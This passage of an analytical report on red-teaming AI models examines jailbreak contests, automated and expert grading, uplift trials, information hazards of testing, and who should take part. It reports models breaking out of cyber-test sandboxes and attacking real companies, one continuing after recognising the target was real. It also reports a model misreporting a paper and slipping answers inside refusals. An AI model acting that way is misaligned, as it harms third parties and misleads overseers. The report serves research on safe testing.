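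An organiser also needs roughly 70 finds across two groups to have a good chance of noticing that one finds flaws twice as fast as the other. At the rate of Anthropic's demo, one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours, collecting that many would take about 250,000 hours. Counting smaller finds, such as a method that gets a detailed answer to one question, would greatly reduce the hours needed.

A list of serious flaws that the crowd found in the open search and the specialists missed would be the strongest evidence for open recruitment. If the crowd did well only on the fixed questions, developers would have good reason to keep using bounties to test safeguards and panels to test for dangerous abilities. If the automated attacker found nearly everything the crowd did, the main reason to recruit large crowds would be to supply it with new ideas. Anthropic's two tests together used about 6,700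 hours of outside participants' time, so a large developer could probably run a study of this kind.

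## Who can tell whether a model's answer is dangerous

Getting past a model's safeguards and judging its answers are different skills. A talent for getting past safeguards, like that of the Melbourne lawyer on Gray Swan's Arena, doesn't help anyone tell sound advice about a pathogen from nonsense, so organisers of open contests still need someone who can judge the answers.

Judging whether an answer is dangerous is hard, partly because a refusal can contain an answer. In April 2026 SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 for a week. In one computer-based task, the model partly or completely refused 23% of attempts, but even then it usually submitted an answer that was partly right. In another, it announced a refusal in every run, but in many runs it then offered an "alternative" that met many of the original criteria. A layperson would probably have recorded that the safeguard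 worked, because recognising the alternative takes some knowledge of biology.

### Specialists, rubrics and models as markers

SecureBio also had three of its own staff, all with PhDs and a combined 36 years of laboratory experience, question the model freely for about 22 hours. They gave the model a set of samples and a research aim, and it proposed experiments that largely matched a follow-up study that was still unpublished. Very few people could have judged that answer. They also caught the model misreporting a paper and repeating the false claim when pressed, until somebody pointed out the error. A reader who didn't know the paper might well have taken the repetition as confirmation.

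This kind of marking is slow, and another team can't repeat the conversation and expect the same result. The model's refusals also kept two of the three from finding out how much it knew about their fields.

An answer key is the cheapest alternative. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes several biology tests in which each question lists four to ten statements, and a program gives credit only if the model selects every true statement and no false one. Anybody can run such a test, but small formatting problems can spoil the marking. The instructions used a dollar sign as a placeholder, and some models copied it into their answers. The program would have treated those answers as missing if Reflection hadn't removed the sign first.

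An answer key doesn't work for free-text answers, so specialists write a *rubric*, a list of points that a good answer must contain and errors that it must not. Reflection used three language models to grade answers against one such rubric and went by the majority. All three were also among the 13 models it was testing, so each helped to grade its own answers. No model could decide a grade alone, which limits the problem, but models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes.

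Rubrics also give credit only for what their writers expected. In one task, Beam often proposed approaches that weren't in the rubric, and the jury gave them little or no credit. The jury was probably right, since Beam's approaches often failed even when they were in the rubric, but the same rule would give no credit to a new idea that worked.

Models may nevertheless be good at applying a rubric once somebody has written it. At RAND, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, had 11 models write instructions for common laboratory techniques. In preliminary tests, their automated grader scored the instructions as well as human experts did with the same rubrics, though the researchers want a more rigorous study before anyone relies on this. If the finding holds, most of the expertise is in the rubric, and specialists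 could spend less time grading and more time writing better rubrics.

Ahmad and colleagues reach a similar view from their experience at OpenAI. They choose between human testers and a standard test based on how much they trust the test. Human testers matter most when a system is so new that nobody is sure what a good test would measure.

### The automated grader in Anthropic's demo

Reading the 300,000 exchanges in Anthropic's public demo at one minute each would have taken a chemist 5,000 hours, more than the entrants spent on the whole contest. Anthropic used Claude instead. By the company's account, Claude compared each submission with an answer to the same question from an internal model without safeguards, and decided whether the two shared enough detail for the submission to count as harmful.

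The grader refused to mark about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question, presumably because it was a model with safeguards and the submissions were about chemical weapons. Most entrants who got a refusal resubmitted. Anthropic later found that about 1% of the refusals on the fourth question should have been passes, or roughly one in a thousand submissions for that question. If Anthropic had run the grader again, 0.26% of submissions across the whole contest would have had a different result.

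Even with an error rate as low as 0.26%, a few wrong grades could change the result of a contest with four winners. Anthropic evidently saw this, because it regraded the submissions of the two entrants who reached the last question and failed it.

The figure also doesn't measure whether a chemist would have agreed with the grader, because Anthropic based it on what a rerun would have changed. If the unprotected model got a question wrong, an entrant who repeated the mistake would have passed, while one who answered correctly using a different approach might have failed, and a rerun would have given the same marks. Anthropic's account of the demo doesn't compare the grader's marks with those of chemists.

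The grader also could not tell where the details in an answer came from. The entrant with the nearly universal jailbreak passed the last question partly by giving the model pieces of the answer. The mark overstated how much the model had helped, because the entrant already had part of the answer.

These weaknesses are tolerable for testing a filter. Anthropic wanted to know whether its classifiers let through about as much detail as an unprotected model would give, and the grader compared those two things. The same method would be useless for measuring the unprotected model's knowledge, because the reference answer would then be what needs checking.

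### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 virologists helped develop its 322 questions about practical laboratory work. The questions are difficult mainly because they require working out why an experiment has gone wrong, a skill researchers usually learn in the lab rather than from textbooks. They cover methods that could be used for good or harm, but leave out overtly hazardous material.

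Specialists also took the test, answering questions in their own sub-areas with access to the internet, and averaged 22.1%. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the specialists on the same questions each had answered. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 and found that the best score on the text-only questions more than quadrupled over that period.

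| Model | Reported | Version of the test | Model's score | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2025 | Original, 322 questions, many with images | 43.8% | 22.1% on average |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release | 2026 | Original | 52.0% | All scored lower |
| Beam | November 2026 | Second version, 107 text-only questions | 52% | 21.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | November 2026 | Second version, 107 text-only questions | 56.4% | 21.1% |

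The second version has different questions, so the last two rows aren't directly comparable with the first two. GLM-5.2, like Beam, is a model anyone can download.

The scoring exaggerates the gap between models and people because a question counts as correct only if every statement in it is judged correctly. If a question has seven statements and a virologist judges each one correctly 80% of the time, she gets the whole question right only 21% of the time (0.8^7), close to what the specialists scored. A model that judges each statement correctly 91% of the time gets 52% (0.91^7). The model is still clearly better, but 91% against 80% is less alarming than 52% against 21%. These figures are only a guide, because they assume seven statements per question and independent judgments.

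Comparisons with individual specialists are also rough, because most of them answered only a small part of a test. In another of SecureBio's tests, the only specialist GPT-5.5 did not outscore had answered just two questions.

Even so, the scores are hard to dismiss, because the specialists had the internet and were working in their own sub-areas, and by 2025 the models outscored most of them. But the VCT doesn't measure how much a model would help someone without training. Virologists wrote the questions in technical language, and an untrained person wouldn't know how to ask them or whether to believe the answers.

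### Why some tests need novices

Uplift depends on who is using the model. A trained biologist corrects a model's small mistakes and knows what to ask next, so her success with it is weak evidence of what a beginner could do. Measuring how much a model helps beginners requires testing it with beginners.

The first trials came close to testing who can tell whether a model's answer is dangerous, but did not quite do so. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists who had PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone did five written research tasks, half of each group with only the internet and half with GPT-4 as well. Biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points out of 10 higher for accuracy than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25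 points higher.

Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it made, although OpenAI notes in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only comparison. With about 25 people in each group, the trial could detect only very large effects. It also can't show whether biologists gained more than students because they knew more, since the two groups used different versions of GPT-4. OpenAI gave the biologists a version that answered everything and the students the ordinary one, and some students spent a good part of their time trying to get round its refusals.

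*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND exercise in which 12 cells of three people each played attackers in one of four scenarios and had seven weeks to write a plan. In each scenario, one cell had only the internet and two also had a language model from the summer of 2023. Three more cells, with less relevant experience, had models too. Eight specialists scored every plan from 1 to 9 for its biology and again for its practicality. Mouton and colleagues combined the two scores with a geometric mean, which gives a lower result than an ordinary average when the scores differ. A plan that scored 9 for biology and 1 for practicality would get 3 instead of 5.

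Plans written with a model did not differ significantly from plans written without one. But only four cells worked without a model, so the exercise could easily have missed a real effect. Mouton and colleagues thought differences between the people in the cells probably mattered more than access to a model.

Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that both organisations may have claimed too much. RAND's researchers concluded that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group, but their exercise covered only planning. Both trials used models that are now long out of date, so the trials are useful mainly for their design.

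The best evidence on real novices comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, none with more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. They randomly chose 77 participants to have access to the internet and the leading models of the time, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had the internet but no language model. Everyone worked alone, without instruction, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used a model.

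The main outcome was finishing three core tasks that together stand in for making a virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from the models. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (from a rate of 6.6% to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (to about 17%).

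Measures of partial progress were more sensitive. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

The novices' difficulties show why specialists couldn't have stood in for them. In one task the models often gave wrong specifications. Participants with models asked for their materials sooner than those without, but got the list right about as often because they couldn't tell which suggestions were wrong. Participants with models thought less of them by the end than near the start, while those without became more confident that a model would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

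The result is very different for tasks done on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of biology problems. Experts using the internet also attempted four of the sets, and novices with models beat them on three. But the models alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were failing to elicit or accept some of what the models could provide.

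A developer can't infer a novice's uplift from a model's test score, because the score overstates what a novice gets out of the model and doesn't measure laboratory work. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025. A trial with models from late 2026 might give different results, but no such trial seems to exist.

### How far to trust the experts

Hong and colleagues' trial also incidentally tested experts' predictions. In a companion study, subject specialists and *superforecasters* (people with an unusually good record at prediction) forecast that 27% of the novices with models and 12% of those without would finish the core tasks. The first figure would have meant about 21 of the 77 people with models finishing, but only four did. The organisers, drawing on expert advice and a pilot, had assumed 40.4% and 18.8% when planning the trial.

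The errors went in both directions. The organisers had expected most novices to fail one task, because people normally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of those working without a model succeeded.

These failures matter for panels because the scores for novices in OpenAI's expert probing are much the same kind of forecast. The trial's forecasters knew the work well, which may partly explain their errors. It's hard for someone who has done a procedure hundreds of times to remember which parts a beginner finds impossible.

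Judging whether an answer is correct should be easier than predicting a stranger's success, but the VCT gives some reason to doubt experts' judgement there too. Specialists working in their own sub-areas fully agreed with an answer key written by other specialists on only about one question in five. The questions are meant to be difficult, and all-or-nothing marking makes the agreement look worse than it is. Still, organisers shouldn't assume that a single virologist will mark a model's troubleshooting advice correctly.

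The best models now outscore the virologists, so a model may turn out to be the right grader for questions like those in the VCT. But grading answers is a different skill from giving them, and a model may make the same mistakes as the model it grades, whereas a virologist makes different ones.

Figures on how often expert markers disagree would help settle this question, but they are hard to find. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, one specialist scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4, a second confirmed the scores, and a model also checked them. OpenAI did not publish a rate of disagreement. The marking was careful, but a second marker who starts from the first one's score will tend to agree with it.

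RAND's design is better because eight markers score each plan. If each marker's score typically misses a plan's true quality by two points, the average of eight misses by only about 0.7 (2 divided by the square root of 8), provided their errors are independent. If all eight wrongly believe that a step is easy, the average will be as wrong as their individual scores. The forecasts for the laboratory trial suggest that experts do share such mistakes.

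Two specialists could measure how often they disagree by separately marking the same 200 answers, which would take each of them about 33 hours at ten minutes an answer. A developer that already pays for a panel could easily add this and publish the rate of agreement without revealing any questions.

### Which tasks need specialists

Specialists are hardest to replace at the start, when somebody must decide which questions are dangerous and what a correct answer contains. Anthropic's demo and Reflection's tests needed little expert time only because somebody had already made these decisions, or because an unprotected model could substitute for the answer key. Open-ended questioning needs specialists throughout because there is no answer key, and the tester has to notice a partial answer inside a refusal or a false claim that cites a real paper.

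Attacking a filter on set questions doesn't require specialists. Neither does applying a good rubric, if Persaud and colleagues' early result holds up, but specialists should still check a sample of the marks, especially for answers the grader called harmless. If a specialist rechecks 500 of those and finds nothing dangerous, then probably fewer than 0.6% of all the answers the grader called harmless are dangerous. In a contest with 100,000 such answers, that could still be as many as 600, so an organiser with a large crowd needs a larger sample.

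Measuring uplift requires specialists to design the tasks and assess the results, and novices to do the tasks. When a developer can't afford a trial and asks a panel to estimate the uplift instead, it should ask for a number, like those Hong and colleagues' forecasters gave, so that a later trial can show how far off the estimate was.

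## What testing gives away, and whether screening prevents it

Testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon can produce information that would help someone make one. The organiser has to write down dangerous questions, and a successful tester ends up with answers to them or a working way past the safeguards. Every extra tester could pass this on, which supporters of vetted panels see as a reason to keep tests small and closed. But the harm from a leak also depends on what the organiser lets testers see, and in 2026 closed tests failed badly in ways that screening the testers could not have prevented.

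### Kinds of information hazard

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), the standard catalogue of these risks, sorts them partly by how the information is conveyed. A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as a weapon's blueprint. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, which may be all a well-prepared person needs. Sometimes showing that something is possible is enough. An *attention hazard* arises when someone draws notice to a dangerous possibility that is already public. There are countless ways to do harm, so an attacker who learns which ones worry the experts has less searching to do.

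Bostrom lists three more routes, which matter less here: people copy a bad example, an action reveals something about the person who takes it, or a vivid description stirs up feelings that a dry one wouldn't. He also sorts hazards by their effects, and the most relevant is the *enemy hazard*, in which an opponent grows stronger by learning something. Bostrom points out that a country that funds military research creates this hazard for itself, because the discoveries leak and it may end up fighting against its own inventions. Red teaming carries a similar risk, though an attacker may find a jailbreak even if testers don't.

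Bostrom doesn't estimate how common or serious these harms are, and he warns that clumsy secrecy can backfire, since an opponent who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a British intelligence officer, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett et al., 2018) argues that the danger of sharing information depends on who might misuse it, so biologists need to consider more than how open or secretive to be. If the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, they probably know the easy discoveries already, and sharing these widely helps defenders more. Publicising even an easy discovery can be risky when the likely attackers are many and unskilled, because most of them wouldn't have made it themselves. An organiser therefore needs a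 threat model to decide what to publish as well as what to test.

Lewis and colleagues also compare a dangerous project to a puzzle, in which a piece is less hazardous when many others are missing and the hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous. They recommend disclosing information in whatever way helps good actors most relative to bad ones. When nobody knows how dangerous something is, they usually favour caution, but they also place a high value on information that clarifies the danger, which red teaming is meant to produce.

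### Four things a test can leak

A test can leak its questions, the model's answers, the method that got past the safeguards, and the fact that the model is vulnerable. The risk of each leak depends on the test's design.

| What leaks | Kind of hazard | Open contest on a protected model | Screened bounty on a protected model | Vetted panel with an unguarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The questions | Attention | Every entrant sees them | Accepted entrants see them | The specialists often write them |
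| The answers | Data | Entrants who beat the safeguards get some | Accepted entrants who beat the safeguards get some | Every tester can get them |
| The method | Idea or data | Entrants may share a jailbreak before the developer repairs the model | An NDA forbids sharing | Testers need little or no jailbreaking |
| The news | Idea and attention | Entrants can announce a success at once | The developer decides whether to announce it | The developer decides whether to announce it |

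A good list of questions can help an attacker even if it contains no answers, because it shows which steps experts consider hard and important. An attacker without training may not know this. The risk is greatest when a contest gives the same expert list to everyone. An open-ended search by amateurs gives away almost nothing of this kind, since they bring only their own ideas.

The model's answers do the most lasting damage, because nobody can take back correct advice about a pathogen. A leaked jailbreak does harm only until the developer blocks it, provided the model runs on the developer's own computers. If anyone can download the model, the jailbreak keeps working on copies that lack the fix. Ahmad and colleagues worry mostly about techniques that are "not yet widely known". A method that has circulated for months adds little to an attacker's options.

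Anthropic's head of global affairs said in 2024 that every model then in use was open to jailbreaks to some extent, so an attacker learns little from hearing that someone has jailbroken a model, and much more from hearing that the model can help with the hardest step. Lewis and colleagues give two examples of governments alerting their enemies to the potential of biological weapons. When Western powers publicly renounced these weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan concluded that they thought them useful, and developed and used its own. Later, American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin a biological weapons programme.

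Journalists can spread hazardous information further than the researchers who publish it. In 2018, scientists published an account of assembling horsepox, a relative of smallpox. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018) describes how media coverage then spelled out the implications, spreading the hazard efficiently whether or not the research was worth its risks. A developer that announces a dangerous capability should expect similar coverage.

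### When another tester does more harm than good

A simple model shows how these risks limit the best size for a test. Suppose that finding a flaw is worth *V*, that a leak does harm *H*, and that each tester has a chance *p* of finding the flaw and a chance *q* of causing a leak. With *n* testers, the expected value of the test is

*V*[1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*] − *H*[1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*].

The expressions in square brackets are the chances that at least one tester finds the flaw and that at least one leaks.

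Let *V* be 100, *p* be 1%, *q* be 0.05% and *H* be 1,000. The first tester adds 1 point of expected value (100 × 0.01) and 0.5 points of expected harm (1,000 × 0.0005), so she is worth admitting. Each further tester adds less value, because somebody else may already have found the flaw. The 73rd adds 0.485 points of value and 0.482 of harm, while the 74th adds 0.480 of value and 0.482 of harm, so the organiser should stop at 73. Beyond about 171 testers, the total expected harm exceeds the total expected value.

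| Harm of a leak (*H*) | Each tester's chance of leaking (*q*) | Best number of testers | Expected value at that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05% | 314 | 81 |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 73 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | None | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 300 | 80 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 70 | 16 |

For the same pool of testers, the best number to admit falls from 314 to none as *H* rises from 100 to 10,000. An organiser can lower *H* by protecting the model, replacing the most dangerous questions or repairing flaws quickly. Screening acts on *q* instead. Making every tester ten times less likely to leak helps almost exactly as much as making a leak ten times less harmful (last two rows), because the expected harm is roughly *n* × *q* × *H* when leaks are rare.

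The organiser can estimate *H* much more reliably than *q*. Specialists can read a list of questions and judge what an attacker would learn from it, but any figure for *q* is a guess. Screening may also lower *p* if it turns away people like the Melbourne lawyer.

The numbers are all invented. The model assumes one flaw, testers who act independently, and no cost for recruiting or paying them. It also treats finding and leaking as unrelated, although a tester who never finds a jailbreak has none to leak. In the model, a second leak does no extra harm, which is reasonable if the first is posted online but not if it reaches only one person. *H* should include only the harm that testing adds. If attackers would soon have found the same jailbreak anyway, a leak only makes the harm happen sooner.

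### How organisers limit the harm of a leak

Gray Swan keeps guardrails on the models in its public contests and also takes precautions with the test environment. According to Kahn, the company builds simulated settings, attacks them and has outsiders attack them to see whether an agent could escape, and then monitors what the agents do. An agent that escapes a test can do harm that no tester intended, so these precautions lower *H* even when nobody leaks anything.

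Organisers can also use substitute questions. In Gray Swan's prompt-injection contest, entrants attacked agents in invented online shops, inboxes and code projects, so the scenarios revealed no real company's secrets. A biology contest could ask about a harmless organism that takes some of the same skills to work with as a dangerous one. The organiser would learn whether people can get past the safeguards, but would have to assume that the safeguards respond to both subjects in the same way.

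Anthropic didn't use substitutes in its public demo of February 2025, so anyone who entered could try its questions about chemical weapons. A successful entrant with bad intentions would have got an answer and, from the automated grader's verdict, some assurance that it was sound. Anthropic points out that real attackers don't normally get such feedback, but one who entered the demo would have. The grader could have reported results only to the organiser, but this would have made the contest slower and less useful to honest entrants.

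After the demo, Anthropic named the general kinds of strategy that had worked, but not the winning prompts. Dziemian and colleagues published their testing software without the attacks. They separately published 95 successful attacks on Qwen, Alibaba's openly downloadable model, after checking that these didn't work on any of the closed models in the contest. Each participating company received the attacks on its own models and on the openly available ones, and only the British and American government testing institutes received everything. Other researchers can ask for an evaluation against a benchmark of 2,679 attacks without seeing the attacks.

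This is close to what Lewis and colleagues recommend, since each company got what it needed for repairs and the public got enough to run its own tests. But the 95 attacks may still work against people who use Qwen, and Dziemian and colleagues can show only that the attacks failed against the closed models of the time. Publishing them moved some of the risk onto users of a weaker model, which is perhaps fair when attackers can already download that model and practise in private.

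### Whether open exercises have caused harm

No harm has been documented from any of the open exercises described so far. Anthropic reports no misuse arising from its demo, and the Gray Swan and DEF CON contests mostly covered subjects where a leaked answer wouldn't help anyone make a weapon.

This record is less reassuring than it sounds, because someone who learned a useful answer from the demo and kept it would leave no trace, and the harm might take years to appear. Even if none of the 339 people Anthropic counted leaked anything, the usual rule for zero events shows only that each person's chance of leaking was probably below about 0.9% (3 divided by 339). The model above used 0.05%, about an eighteenth of that. At 0.9%, with *H* at 1,000, even the first tester would do more expected harm than good.

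In Anthropic's demo, strangers attacked a filter on a dangerous subject for a week with no known bad result, and Anthropic learned that the filter could fail. This is evidence against the strongest claim for closed testing, that admitting strangers is plainly reckless. But the demo used a model from 2024, and a successful attack on a much more capable model could give away far more.

### Closed tests that reached real companies

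On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test through a previously unknown software flaw and then got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six in which it had attacked a total of three real organisations.

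Irregular, a company that builds cyber tests for AI developers, had supplied the test environment. In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional target. Its instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Claude reached real systems and generally took them for part of the exercise. In the worst incident, it extracted credentials and gained access to a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, malicious software it had put on a public website ran on 15 real systems.

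One of the three models kept attacking after recognising that its target was real. Another suspected that its target was real, but then reasoned that it was a simulation again. The newest stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic sees this as consistent with newer models behaving better, but warns against concluding much from three incidents.

Nolan (2026) noted that Anthropic was the second major AI company to disclose such an attack that month. Meta confirmed an incident in August. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. Irregular then acknowledged that the breaches at all four developers came from the same problem in its tests. The Hugging Face attack was a separate incident. According to *Anthropic scanned 481 million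 transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found four evaluations, all built by the same partner, in which its models had reached the open internet.

The failures in these cases came from machines and from a misunderstanding between two companies. No tester leaked anything, so no background check would have helped. In the model, these failures are better treated as a fixed risk of running the test than as part of *p* or *q*. If a leak or escape does 1,000 points of harm and the organiser's own systems have a 2% chance of causing one, the expected loss is 20 points. The best test at that level of harm was worth only 16 points, so it would no longer be worth running, however carefully the organiser chose the testers.

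The number of runs also matters more than the number of people when machines do the testing. Six attacks in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500, but developers now do so many runs that even this low rate produces incidents.

Closed testing made the accidents worse in one respect, because the models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic adds before release. The company says those safeguards would have blocked what happened. Developers turn them off only in closed tests, so a public contest on a protected model would have been less likely to end this way. But the failures did not depend on excluding the public, and an open contest with unprotected models in the same environment could have been much worse. So although the incidents show that closed tests need to be secure, they are little evidence that open tests are safe.

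### A restricted model and a vendor's contractor

Another reported case is directly relevant to screening. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model good at finding software flaws, to a few companies that would use it to strengthen their defences. On 21 April Bloomberg reported that outsiders were already using it. According to The Next Web, they belonged to a group that gathers information about unreleased AI models, and they gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

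According to TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'*, one member of the group that accessed Mythos reportedly worked for a contractor and had permission to evaluate Anthropic's models. The group reportedly combined that access with details from an earlier data breach at another company to guess where the model was. Fortune (2026) relayed that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks but had kept using it since its release.

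Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating the report, and said it had no evidence that the access had spread beyond a vendor's environment. If Bloomberg's account is right, the access came through somebody a vendor had trusted to test models. That is the kind of leak *q* represents, in a programme where *q* was supposed to be very low. A small official list of users also doesn't show how many people at each company and contractor can reach the model, so an organiser that counts ten vetted organisations as ten testers may undercount them by a factor of a hundred.

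### What secrecy costs

The incidents at Irregular went undetected for about three months. Anthropic dates the earliest to April, and neither of the two affected organisations it had reached by 30 July had noticed anything. *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson) quotes Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, who pointed out that Anthropic found the attacks because it started looking, and that nobody knows how widespread such attacks are.

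Anthropic searched in July because OpenAI had published, and it found a problem of its own that it hadn't suspected. If OpenAI had dealt privately with Hugging Face, Anthropic might not have searched then, and real companies might still not know that an AI model had taken their credentials. Lewis and colleagues warn that withholding information makes accidents by well-meaning people more likely.

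Irregular disclosed much less. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 7 August the firm declined to say whether any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were affected. Irregular later said it had told the relevant developers in late July, so it presumably already knew about Google. Its 14 August review did not give the total number of attacks, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that Irregular's wording made several breaches sound like one. Irregular may have owed its clients confidentiality, but the public waited about seven weeks to learn of the fourth developer.

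Partial information misled people in the meantime. Constantin argues that four developers losing control of four models would be evidence about what models can do, while one badly configured test environment is mostly a problem of managing a supplier. Bostrom makes the general point that when partial information is the danger, the best response may be to release more information.

Secrecy can also delay the discovery of a mistake. Lewis and colleagues describe two papers on what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins couldn't neutralise. The scientists withheld its genetic sequence so that nobody could use it as a weapon, and a journal agreed because no treatment was known. Withholding the sequence also limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment or check the work. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the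 earlier findings, including the claim about antitoxins that had justified the secrecy.

Claims about dangerous models can have the same weakness. Anthropic may well have been right to withhold its 2023 biosecurity panel's evidence, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the panel had overrated or underrated the danger. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that people with access to secrets gain status and power from them and so tend to see publication as a threat. Developers also have a commercial interest in secrecy, since a secret test can spare them embarrassment.

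Developers can let outsiders check their results without publishing hazardous details. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the affected organisations, but said it was in talks with METR about an outside review in which METR would see all of them. METR could check the company's account of the incidents and publish a judgement, though Anthropic would have chosen the reviewer. Dziemian and colleagues gave their full data to two government institutes, which can test the results without making the attacks public.

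Anthropic's bounty rules ban disclosure of even resolved jailbreaks. This is hard to justify on safety grounds alone, because details of a blocked jailbreak are less useful to attackers and may help other developers whose models have the same weakness. A better rule would let Anthropic warn other developers privately and wait for them to fix their models, then allow publication unless the method still worked on an important model.

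Before recruiting anyone, organisers should agree on what to publish, when, and who may see the unpublished results. Lewis and colleagues found that late attempts to suppress research can draw attention to the details that worry people and reveal to attackers which approaches experts fear most. Organisers who have settled these rules in advance can hold back a dangerous answer without a public argument over it.

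## Who counts as a participant when the knowledge is specialist

Developers usually write most of the rules of a test, including those on what testers may publish. Testers accept these rules whether they join through an open call or by invitation. This raises the question of whether testers help decide how safe a model should be or only supply information to the people who decide.

Participation, in the stronger sense, gives people a share of the decision, whereas consultation only asks for their views. Most vetted panels are consultation, because specialists score a model's answers and the company then decides whether to release it. Anthropic's biosecurity experts had somewhat more influence in 2023 because they helped decide which information counted as dangerous, but there is no sign that they had a vote on releasing the model.

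Open contests are closer to a search that pays only the winners. Entrants spent about 3,700 hours on Anthropic's public demo and the winners shared $55,000, an average of about $15 for each hour spent, just below California's minimum wage of $16.50. Nearly all of the 339 entrants received nothing. Gray Swan's two contests in 2025 each paid an average of about $86 per entrant. Many people probably enter for fun, practice or reputation, so low pay needn't make a contest unfair. But entrants have no more say than panel members over what the company does with their findings, and usually less over what it tests.

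### Kinds of expertise

Sociologists of science debated a similar problem long before language models were red-teamed. They had collected cases in which people without credentials knew something that official experts had missed. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) accepted these findings but objected that they set no limit on who should contribute to a technical decision. If credentials don't settle the question, it isn't obvious why anyone should be excluded.

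Collins and Evans proposed classifying people by what they can do, using three levels drawn from their own fieldwork among scientists. A newcomer has no expertise in the field. Someone with *interactional expertise* can hold an interesting conversation with the specialists and analyse what they do. Someone with *contributory expertise* can do the work and add to it. A virologist who runs experiments has contributory expertise, while a policy researcher who has spent ten years talking to virologists may have only interactional expertise.

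*Experience-based experts* have a specialist skill that no degree or certificate recognises. Collins and Evans dislike the phrase "lay expertise" because a layperson is by definition not an expert, and they stress that these experts belong to small groups rather than being spread through the public. Experience alone isn't enough, since someone can have years of practice at something anyone could do just as well, such as lying in bed. A science degree doesn't help outside its own subject, so Collins and Evans treat a physicist who comments on virology as a member of the public.

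The Melbourne lawyer who led Gray Swan's original Arena is an example of an experience-based expert. Collins and Evans give computer hackers as another example, and say that computer companies don't welcome their help. They also describe scientists asking stage magicians to help investigate paranormal claims, because magicians know how people get fooled. Developers use jailbreakers similarly. But Collins and Evans warn scientists against leaving the whole decision to magicians, and developers should be as careful with jailbreakers.

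Two groups can combine their knowledge even if only one of them understands the other's language. Collins and Evans think that group must then take responsibility for combining the knowledge, and that the other group needs a representative who can check the result. NNSA took this responsibility when it turned secret findings into a list that Anthropic's staff could use. On an ordinary panel, the developer's staff take it, which gives them a lot of influence over how the final report presents a virologist's warning.

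### Sheep farmers and AIDS activists

*Misunderstood misunderstanding* (Wynne, 1992) describes the best-known case of experience-based expertise. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, rain left radioactive caesium on the hills of Cumbria in northern England. Scientists first said that it would have no effect. Six weeks later the government banned the sale of sheep from the area, saying the ban would last three weeks, and then extended it indefinitely. The scientists had assumed that the soil would lock the caesium away, as alkaline clay does, but the hills have acid peat, so plants kept taking up the caesium and sheep kept eating it.

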